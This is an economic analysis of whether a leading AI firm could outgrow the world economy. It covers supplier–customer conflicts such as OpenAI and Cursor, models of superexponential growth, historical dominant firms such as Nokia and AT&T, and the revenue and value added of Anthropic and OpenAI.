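An AI firm has more reason to enter a customer's market when the customer adds little to the AI it buys, because the firm can then match the customer's product without learning a new trade. That may be why the clearest case so far is coding software. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its business on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while all three sold their own coding tools. PYMNTS reported that when Anthropic passed a $5 billion revenue milestone in 2025, about $1.2 billion of it came from Cursor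 and GitHub Copilot, another coding tool. Anthropic was therefore competing with two customers that provided nearly a quarter of its revenue.

So an AI firm can sell to a customer while competing with it, at least for a while. The arrangement seems to have been harder on Cursor. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates that Cursor had $4 billion of annualised revenue and a gross margin of about −20%, so it spent roughly $1.20 on direct costs for every dollar of sales. The investor Tunguz thought its dependence on suppliers with competing products was squeezing its margins. Cursor may also have kept its prices low to grow, in which case its investors were paying for some of its customers' AI.

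Anthropic still depends on a few buyers, though less on any one of them. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Muppidi and Hirsch noted that many customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time. The top 1% of customers account for 80% of business revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by PYMNTS. Customers this large can negotiate and can afford to develop alternatives.

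### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, the owner of xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding tool that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't give Cursor any new ones before then.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms. It accuses Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought it, and notes that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time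 after a change of ownership.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* describes. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in Cursor, now called Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement also covers OpenAI's newest models, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their output, but the companies haven't published the details or the price.

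The case shows that an AI supplier may threaten to stop supplying a customer when a rival AI developer buys it. OpenAI had been selling its own coding tool while supplying Cursor, and it gave notice only after the sale to SpaceX, so the case isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted to replace Cursor. OpenAI may also have wanted to weaken a competitor, and outsiders can't tell how much that mattered compared with the reason it gave. They don't know why it changed its mind either. Clubic relays speculation by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power.

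The threat would not have ruined Cursor either. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its users' traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The same threat would have been an emergency if that share had been 95%. Programmers could also have kept using those models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud company, and Anthropic promised to provide more computing for Claude in Cursor.

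### Why customers use several suppliers

Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". A customer that no longer trusts its supplier to be neutral can buy from several at once. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a product that relies on one AI supplier, and adapting the product to another model would take six months. If there is a 10% chance each year of losing access, the expected loss is $5 million a year. With a second supplier already connected, the interruption might last two weeks, and the expected loss falls to about $400,000 a year. The company should therefore be willing to spend up to $4.6 million a year to keep the second supplier ready.

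Preparing for a cutoff also makes AI cheaper for the customer. Once a customer can switch suppliers in two weeks, its main supplier can't charge much more than the second one does, even if the customer never switches. The more customers suspect that their AI supplier will enter their industry, the more of them will pay for this protection, and the smaller the share of its AI's value the supplier can capture. Customers who want a second supplier also give rivals revenue they can spend on training.

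Some customers go further and make their own models. Cursor built one of its coding models, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. SpaceX, which bought Cursor, has its own model, but Grok Build says it will keep offering models from several companies, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. AI developers also depend on one another. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so SpaceX, like OpenAI, now sells to one of its main competitors.

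Marciniak (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that using several models doesn't make customers fully independent. The models may all run on the same few companies' chips and clouds, and those companies can be suppliers, investors and competitors of the same customer. Free models make it easier to develop an alternative, but somebody still has to provide the computers.

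Governments may also remove some of the alternatives. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reported that Cursor told two committees of the US Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded that no American open model offered the combination of price and performance the market needed. If American companies had to give up the Chinese models before a comparable replacement existed, the leading closed developers could charge them more.

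## If larger economies grow faster, could one firm pull away from the rest?

If two countries both grow at a steady 3% a year, one that starts twice as large as the other stays twice as large. But if growth rates rise as economies get larger, which economists call superexponential growth, the larger country keeps pulling further ahead even when both have the same technology. Advanced AI is the main reason to expect such growth, and in principle a firm could pull ahead in the same way.

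### Why size might speed up growth

A country that doubles its machines and workers should be able to produce about twice as much, since it can build a second copy of every workplace. A larger economy can also pay more people to look for better methods, and a better method works in both copies at no extra cost. Doubling machines and workers should therefore more than double output. The feedback from output to further growth is weak today because a richer country can build more factories, but its population doesn't grow any faster. AI and robots that replaced workers would remove this limit, because people could use the machines' output to build more of them.

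Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be. In their model

*output = A × K^β*

where *K* is everything people can buy more of, including AI workers, and *A* is the level of technology. If β is 1, doubling *K* doubles output. Research raises *A*, but new ideas get harder to find. They used an estimate for the United States in which 1% more research effort eventually raises *A* by about 0.32%. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β has to be above 0.68. In other words, doubling all the inputs only has to raise output by 60%.

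They also calculated that growth could be very fast without any of this feedback. If the computing for an AI that does one person's work costs $15,000, an economy that invests at least a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year. This result depends on a rough guess about how much computing a human brain does. If that guess were ten times higher, the economy would have to invest everything it produces to grow that fast. Because growth in this version doesn't depend on the size of the economy, a small economy with the same AI would grow as fast as a large one, and no leader would pull away.

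### Two economies with the same equation

The simplest equation for superexponential growth is

*dY/dt = a × Y²*

where *Y* is output, *dY/dt* is how fast it rises, and *a* is a constant. The percentage growth rate is *a* × *Y*, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. If output starts at *Y₀*, then after *t* years it is

*Y = Y₀ / (1 − a × Y₀ × t)*

Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40. If *a* is 0.0005 for both, the first initially grows by 3% a year and the second by 2%.

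| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A few months after year 33, the larger economy's output becomes infinite, while the smaller one's has reached only 120. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something the equation leaves out, such as land or the time it takes to build a power station, must slow growth before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar path for AI that improves itself. Growth accelerates while each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last, then settles at a fast but steady rate, and finally stops at some maximum level.

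The squared term also exaggerates how quickly a leader pulls away. With β at 1, the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu used imply an exponent of about 1.3 instead of 2. Once the two economies' combined output has grown a hundredfold, the larger one produces 99% of it with an exponent of 2, but only 82% with 1.3.

### A $50 billion firm against the world

The equation looks hopeless for a firm. Suppose a firm produces $50 billion a year, the rest of the world produces about $120 trillion, and both have the same *a*. If the rest of the world starts out growing by 3% a year, the firm grows by about 0.001%. When the rest of the world's output becomes infinite after 33 years, the firm still produces about $50 billion. To get there first, it needs an *a* about 2,400 times as large as everyone else's. (With an exponent of 1.3, about ten times is enough, because size matters less.)

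Since the growth rate is *a* × *Y*, the factor of 2,400 only means that the firm has to start out growing faster than the rest of the world, as leading AI firms already do. But under this equation, the output of a firm growing at 100% a year would become infinite within twelve months, so the equation clearly doesn't describe how such firms grow now. Their growth comes largely from new customers and investors' money, both of which the rest of the world provides, whereas *a* is supposed to measure what a producer gains by reinvesting its own output.

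### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The fullest version of the argument is about countries. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asked whether the country leading in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He called his conclusions speculative.

He started with two countries on the same accelerating path, one of them 50% larger. At 3% growth, the larger country is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead as growth accelerates. If output later doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in 14 years, so the leader becomes 128 times as large as the other country.

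The obvious objection is that countries that trade with one another grow as one economy, so what matters is the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson replied that the argument still works for any country or bloc with more than half of world output. He thought a leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

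Britain's history shows that a technological lead can greatly increase a country's share of world output. But Britain started from a small share and never came close to producing half the total, so it is not a precedent for the rest of the argument.

No country makes everything it needs, either. Making advanced chips takes companies in several countries, and Davidson imagined that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output before would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. A country with a quarter of world output can't make that threat, because if it stopped trading, its share would shrink towards zero.

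Davidson found the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Others can copy what the leader has to discover. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology from abroad, and other developers found it much easier to reproduce OpenAI's o1 model after the company published a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might be most profitable when it tells German workers how to make robots in German factories. The robots, and the factories that build the next generation of them, would then be in Germany.

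Judging by past attempts, a leading firm may struggle to keep its technology from spreading. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but from the 1780s to the 1840s smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints, until Parliament gave up and repealed the bans. AI might be easier to keep secret than spinning machines. In *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, a commenter argued that leaks would mostly stop once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The commenter thought even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Having AIs do the research might keep it secret, but a competitor could still buy a robot and take it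 apart.

Davidson's last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expect this might refuse to join. He replies that a shared ideology, or promises that AI helps to enforce, might hold a bloc together, or that its members might take the risk. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

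He also considered a route that doesn't depend on accelerating growth. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources could become far larger than everyone else. Unless claiming resources is winner-takes-all, a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of them. But claiming them could still make a temporary lead permanent, because without new resources the leader eventually reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up.

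Davidson thought the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He was unsure whether any country would make that effort, and thought the most likely case was the United States and its allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

### From a country to a firm

A government that wants to keep technology at home has to stop thousands of companies from making profitable sales, whereas a chief executive can simply decide not to sell. Davidson therefore expected the spread of technology to be less of a problem for a firm than for a country.

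Most of the other steps are harder for a firm than for a country. A country with a quarter of world output has to double its share to reach half, but a firm with $50 billion of output has to increase its share about 1,200-fold. Until then, the argument about trading blocs works against the firm, because everyone else can trade without it. Two halves of the world would both suffer if they stopped trading with each other, but an ordinary firm that stopped trading with the world would bear nearly all of the loss.

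The reply about precedent also gives a reason to doubt that a firm could pull away. A government can stop part of a country from breaking away because it has police, courts and an army. It can use the same powers to break up a firm, tax it or take it over. A firm's data centres, factories and mines are in some state's territory, and the firm relies on that state to enforce its contracts and protect its property. A claim on resources in space would need the same protection.

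Production abroad is less of a problem for a firm than for a country, because a firm can own factories in many countries. If an American firm makes robots in its own German factory, the robots add to Germany's output but also to the firm's value added, though Germany could still tax the factory.

Davidson thought a firm could outgrow the world in two steps, though he considered it unlikely. It would first need to monopolise the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings, before a rival caught up. He estimated the world's stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, so the firm would have to use its machines to build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion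 of them and doubled that amount every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

The next table shows how long it would take a firm with $1 trillion of capital to match $400 trillion elsewhere.

| Time for the firm's capital to double | If other capital doesn't grow | If other capital grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 8.9 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |
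| 1 year | 8.6 years | 14 years |

Davidson first estimated that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI arrived. At that speed, a firm would need a monopoly lasting roughly a decade to pull away from the rest. He later thought much faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might greatly improve its own software before the race to build machines began. Free models have recently been four to ten months behind the best closed ones, and a lead that long would be enough only if capital doubled about every month.

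The table also assumes that the firm's machines can build everything needed to make more machines. If they can't, a supplier of something essential can demand a large part of the gains. ASML, a Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, could refuse a bad offer and wait a few months until a second firm had similar AI. The first firm could try to build its own chip-printing machines, but it would lose months of its lead doing so.

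### Physical limits and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine reasons why AI might not produce explosive growth, which they defined as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a year. Natural resources seem to leave a lot of room for growth. They estimated that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if people used resources no more efficiently, world output could therefore grow perhaps a hundredfold before it reached these limits.

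How quickly people can build seems more likely to matter. For output to grow by 30% a year, the stock of machines, buildings and power stations has to grow about that fast. China's economy grew by around 10% a year for long periods and around 15% in its best years, so the world would have to grow about twice as fast as China did at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI could help make growth that fast possible. Chips were also scarce when they wrote. By their estimate, all the world's computers could have simulated at most 100 million workers.

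Erdil and Besiroglu compared regulation of AI to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Governments could restrict large training runs or require human supervision in hospitals and courts, but they would give up enormous economic and military gains. Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of the nine objections unlikely to block explosive growth. Because several could be right, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 50%, assuming AI can do nearly all work.

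These resource limits do little to stop a single firm from becoming very large, but they hinder it when it is close to outgrowing everyone else. A firm that uses 0.1% of the world's electricity can double its use by outbidding other customers for another 0.1%. To double again once it uses 30%, it has to pay far higher prices or build power stations on a scale nobody has attempted. The firm also has to buy land and get planning permission, while a government can take land or change the rules.

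### How much do weak links slow growth?

Work that AI can't do may slow growth more than a lack of land or energy would. Jones calls such tasks weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Economists disagree about how much weak links slow growth, partly because they make different assumptions about the people AI replaces.

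Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at a third of all work, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Output rises by just under a fifth if nothing else changes, as in a calculation by Jones and Tonetti. It rises by 78% if the people and machines that AI replaces move into the remaining work, as in the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use.

That formula gives very large gains when AI can do nearly everything. The table shows how many times as large output becomes.

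| Share of tasks AI can't do | Elasticity 0.33 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 128 | 4,100 |
| 10% | 32 | 3,200 | 1 million |
| 5% | 89 | 36,000 | 64 million |

The largest numbers aren't realistic, because they require an unlimited supply of AI. If AI did only ten times as much of every task as people and machines do now, output could rise at most tenfold. The growth rate also depends on the speed of automation. A 10,000-fold rise spread evenly over 80 years is about 12% a year, much faster than today but well short of 30%.

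Jones and Tonetti also simulated what happens when automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In a simplified version of their model, income follows the same kind of equation as before, with an exponent they call Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. They approximate it as

*Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3%*

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks, and the 3% is the economy's initial growth rate.

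At the historical automation rate of about 1.7% a year, the full model gives a Φ of 0.95, and growth rises slowly, reaching 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, at about 4% a year, Φ would be 2.06, almost the same as in the squared equation. Growth would then approach 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. In the simplified equation, income becomes infinite 23 years after the simulation starts in 2020, but in the full model weak links delay this to about 40 years.

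The slow forecast is sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changes, the approximate formula gives a Φ of 1.3 even at the historical automation rate. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fastest scenario, which it quotes as 13% growth by 2040, assumes automation will come too late. It forecasts at least 30% by then. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), economists and AI optimists disagree mainly because economists see weak links as serious constraints on growth.

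A firm that has automated all its own work still has to wait for suppliers that rely on human workers. It can pull away only if it automates their work too, or finds so many suppliers that none of them delays it.

### When could a firm gain by refusing to trade?

A firm that refuses to sell its AI loses revenue, but it may gain on the rest of the world if others grow much more slowly without the AI. Suppose that when the firm sells its AI, it grows by 60% a year and everyone else by 40%. Suppose also that if it keeps the AI to itself and nobody else has anything similar, it grows by 50% and everyone else by 5%.

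| Firm's policy | Firm's output after five years | Firm's size relative to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the AI | 10.5 times as large | 1.9 times as large |
| Keep it, with no rival | 7.6 times as large | 5.9 times as large |
| Keep it, while a rival sells similar AI | 7.6 times as large | 1.4 times as large |

If a rival sells similar AI, everyone else still grows by 40% even when the firm does not trade with them. The firm loses income and ends up with a smaller share than if it had traded.

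Even without a rival, the firm's output after five years is 28% lower than if it had sold its AI, so its shareholders would normally prefer to trade. Withholding the AI makes financial sense if the firm can later use its larger share to make up the loss, for example by charging monopoly prices or claiming resources that nobody else can reach. Davidson made a similar point about countries. A leading country that withholds its technology is poorer at first but could end up richer if world output eventually stops growing and the country keeps its larger share. It could also end up poorer if continued trade would have let the world reach a higher level of output.

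The firm can keep buying chips, energy and materials while it withholds its AI, unless its suppliers agree to make access to the AI a condition of sale. Governments could end the arrangement even if every supplier accepted it. If the firm's refusal to sell cut everyone else's growth from 40% to 5%, other businesses in its own country would lose a lot of money, and voters would know to blame the firm. The government could order the firm to license its AI, or take control of it for military reasons. It might instead protect the firm in return for taxes and access to the technology, but then the firm would share its gains with the state and could no longer decide alone whom to trade with.

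## How close have firms come, and how fast are AI firms growing now?

Firms have often dominated an industry, but very few have produced a large share of an economy's output. National oil companies such as Saudi Aramco are the main exception, and they do so by exporting one product. Among other firms, the Finnish phone maker Nokia is the best-measured case.

### Nokia in Finland

Nokia contributed a quarter of Finland's growth from 1998 to 2007, according to value-added figures from the Research Institute of the Finnish Economy (ETLA, 2012). Its share of GDP was much smaller, peaking at about 4% in 2000.

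Finland's economy grew by roughly 40% over the period, so a firm that supplied a quarter of the increase should have ended up with at least 7% of output. Falling prices probably explain why Nokia's share was smaller. Growth statistics measure the volume of production, and phones kept getting better and cheaper, so Nokia contributed far more to the growth in volume than it gained in share of spending. The same could happen to an AI firm whose prices fall quickly.

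Nokia became this large by specialising. It had once made paper, cables and rubber boots, and ETLA's study *NOKIA* traces its change from a conglomerate into a pure telecommunications company. Apple, a computer company, entered the phone market in 2007, phones running Google's software followed, and Nokia lost most of its customers. By 2012 it was a slight drag on the Finnish economy, according to ETLA figures reported by Quartz. In 2015 it produced €2.2 billion of value added, about 1% of GDP. Finance Finland's *Financial companies feed Finland's economic growth* reports that Nokia still ranked first among Finnish companies in ETLA's ranking, just ahead of two banks.

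Finland stagnated for years afterwards, but its paper exports were also falling and Europe was in a debt crisis, so Nokia's decline can't explain all of it. Some of what people had learned at Nokia remained useful after its phone business declined. *Ex-Nokians Eagerly Became Entrepreneurs and Business Angels* (Rouvinen, Breznitz and Pajarinen, 2025) found that former employees were more than twice as likely as a comparison group to start companies. Those companies' revenue grew 16% faster on average, although fewer of them survived.

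Nokia also shows that revenue is a poor measure of a firm's share of an economy. MacSurfer's *How Nokia's Lumia hopes carry the weight of a nation* put Nokia's 2011 revenue at 20% of Finland's GDP, five times the firm's share of Finnish output even in its best year. That revenue included the value of parts Nokia bought from other companies and of the many phones it made abroad.

### Four other giants

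Value-added figures like ETLA's are rare elsewhere, so for most large firms the available measures are revenue and market share.

| Firm | Size | How it grew | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | About 90% of US oil refining around 1880 | One niche | New oilfields and rivals, then a court-ordered break-up in 1911 |
| AT&T | Revenue just under 2% of US GDP in 1983 | One niche, partly because the government required it | Break-up in 1984 |
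| Samsung Electronics | Revenue about 13% of South Korea's GDP in 2022 | A few related niches, with sister companies in many others | Swings in chip prices, Chinese phone makers |
| Amazon | Revenue about 2% of US GDP in 2024 | Several sectors | Slower growth as it got larger, about 11% in 2024 |

By the time the Supreme Court dissolved Standard Oil, its share of refining had already fallen to about 65%, mainly because other companies found oil in places it didn't control, such as Texas.

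AT&T is the closest precedent for a firm with a general-purpose technology. Its laboratory invented the transistor in 1947, and the company could have used it to enter computing and many other industries. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service and to license its existing patents. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that other companies then built more on those patents, except in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market. Politics was therefore part of the reason other firms developed most of the transistor's uses.

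The Samsung group has businesses in shipbuilding, construction and insurance as well as electronics, but its success didn't carry over to every industry it entered. It began selling cars in 1998, and two years later, after a financial crisis, it sold most of that business to Renault. Samsung Electronics still depends heavily on memory chips, and when their price collapsed in 2023, its revenue fell by 14%.

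Amazon has spread further than the other three, into shops, cloud computing, advertising, films and groceries. About half of its 2024 revenue paid for goods and shipping, so its value added was probably closer to 1% of US GDP than 2%. Cloud computing brought in 17% of its sales but 58% of its operating profit. It has given up on restaurant delivery and a medical service for employers. Amazon hasn't been equally successful in every sector it entered, despite cheap capital and some of the best software in the world.

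### Concentration and superstar firms

Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann (2024) used a century of US tax statistics to measure the share of corporate assets owned by the largest companies. The top 1% of corporations owned about 70% in the early 1930s and 97% in the 2010s. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and those industries also tended to grow faster.

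This is evidence that economies of scale have become stronger. But the United States has several million corporations, so the top 0.1% is still thousands of firms, most of them specialised.

David Autor and colleagues (2020) studied "superstar" firms, the ones that lead their industries, using data from 1982 to 2012 from the US economic census, which covers nearly every business. In the average manufacturing industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from 38% to 43%. Labour's share of income fell most in the industries that concentrated most, mainly because sales moved to firms that already paid out little of their income as wages. A superstar can therefore take a large part of its industry's income without employing many people, as an AI firm presumably would.

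Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon (2019) studied the largest US firms by market value over about sixty years, using the kind of weights Hulten's theorem requires. They found that these firms' contribution to productivity growth had fallen by more than a third since 2000. Their data end before the AI boom. Xavier Gabaix (2011) calculated that events at the hundred largest US firms together explain about a third of the year-to-year variation in the country's growth.

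Fast growth also tends not to last. Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok (2003) followed US companies from the 1950s to the 1990s and found that few sustained high growth for many years. The number that sustained high profit growth was about what would be expected by chance. This is a reason not to extrapolate from any company's recent growth, including that of AI developers.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

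Anthropic's figures are now fairly reliable because it had to file accounts before selling shares. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the company's filed revenue by year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures for the latest quarters, which auditors haven't checked. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from investor documents and anonymous sources.

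| Company and period | Revenue | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
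| OpenAI, July–September 2025 | about $3.4 billion | Implied by an unnamed source |
| OpenAI, April–June 2026 | about $6.7 billion | Implied by an unnamed source |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, end of September 2026 | about $50 billion a year (run rate) | Press report on investor documents |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion a year (run rate) | Press report |

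OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was US$10 billion, nearly 50% higher than in the previous quarter and almost three times as high as a year earlier, according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) attributes the US$10 billion figure to the company's president, Greg Brockman, speaking at a conference, which would make it a company statement.

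Run rates deserve more caution than quarterly revenue. In September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, but investor documents that the Financial Times saw put it closer to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) traces the mistake to investors who added 70% growth to a $40 billion figure. A person familiar with the matter instead told CNBC that the higher number included all the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make it comparable with Anthropic's.

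The two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a cost. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) points out that this makes Anthropic look larger than a company that records only what it keeps. Comparing value added instead would remove the difference, because it excludes the cloud company's cut either way.

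Both companies' growth has slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Lower prices and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Futurum reported that the company's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, and an unnamed source told Reuters that it had reached $65 billion by the end of July. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is only $68 billion, so if the July figure is right, sales can't have grown very quickly in August and September.

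OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't change between the end of September and the end of November, and the quarter was nearly 20% below the company's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company had just grown by half in one quarter, so two flat months aren't enough to establish a trend.

### From revenue to output share

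The two companies' combined third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $108 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* cites a World Bank figure of $118 trillion for last year's world output, and the International Monetary Fund projects about $126 trillion for 2026. The two companies' revenue is roughly 0.09% of either figure.

Their output share is smaller because they buy so much computing from others. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including $9.8 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting that $9.8 billion from third-quarter revenue leaves $7.1 billion, or about $28 billion a year. If Anthropic bought nearly all its computing from other firms, its value added was at most 0.023% of world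 output.

A year earlier, Anthropic spent more on computing than it received from customers, so its value added by this measure was slightly negative. The improvement is worth about $31 billion a year. World output is rising by about $8 trillion a year in dollar terms, so Anthropic's growth share is around 0.4%, which is large for a company with 5,300 employees.

The calculation may understate Anthropic's value added. National accounts can treat software that a company develops for its own long-term use as investment, which adds to its output. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, notes that companies often record the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense instead. Counting training as investment would raise Anthropic's value added, but even if that figure doubled, it would be less than 0.05% of world output. OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. Its adjusted losses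 widened in the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

AI as a whole already contributes noticeably to growth. Estevao reported that US investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. This spending is income for chip designers, builders, power companies and many others, and some of it pays for imports.

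### Three growth rates

The next table applies the share formula, starting from Anthropic's value added of about $28 billion and a world economy of $126 trillion, and assumes the rest of the economy grows 3% a year. The lowest growth rate shown for Anthropic is Amazon's average sales growth between 2010 and 2020.

| Growth of the firm's value added | Years until it produces 1% of output | Years until it supplies half of growth | Years until it produces half of output |
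|---|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% a year | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| 27% a year | 18 | 30 | 40 |

The first row assumes that Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its third-quarter rate, or 4.6-fold a year. After two and a half years, the company's value added would be about $1.4 trillion. If computing still took 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would be spending nearly $2 trillion a year on computing. According to Rijo, its present computing contracts total $895 billion over the next two decades. Suppliers would have to build chips, power stations and data centres far faster than anyone has ordered them.

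Anthropic would have to grow more than fiftyfold to reach 1% of world output, which would take just under six years at the comparatively modest rate of doubling every year. Amazon's revenue grew elevenfold in the ten years from 2010, starting from half of Anthropic's current revenue. To keep doubling, Anthropic would have to sell a great deal outside programming and office work. It would also need free models to stay behind its own, or customers to keep preferring the leader anyway.

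Amazon's pace comes from one of the best decades in business history. A company would have to sustain it for nearly two decades to produce 1% of world output, and for four decades to produce half. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that even Amazon's pace is an optimistic assumption for a company chosen because it has recently grown fast.

A fourth possibility is that growth keeps slowing. Anthropic's quarterly growth rate in the third quarter was about a third of the rate in the second. If the rate kept falling by two-thirds each quarter, revenue would level off at $21 billion a quarter, only about 24% above the third quarter's. Two growth rates are far too few to support either this projection or the one in the first row. Anthropic itself has warned that growth may slow significantly (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

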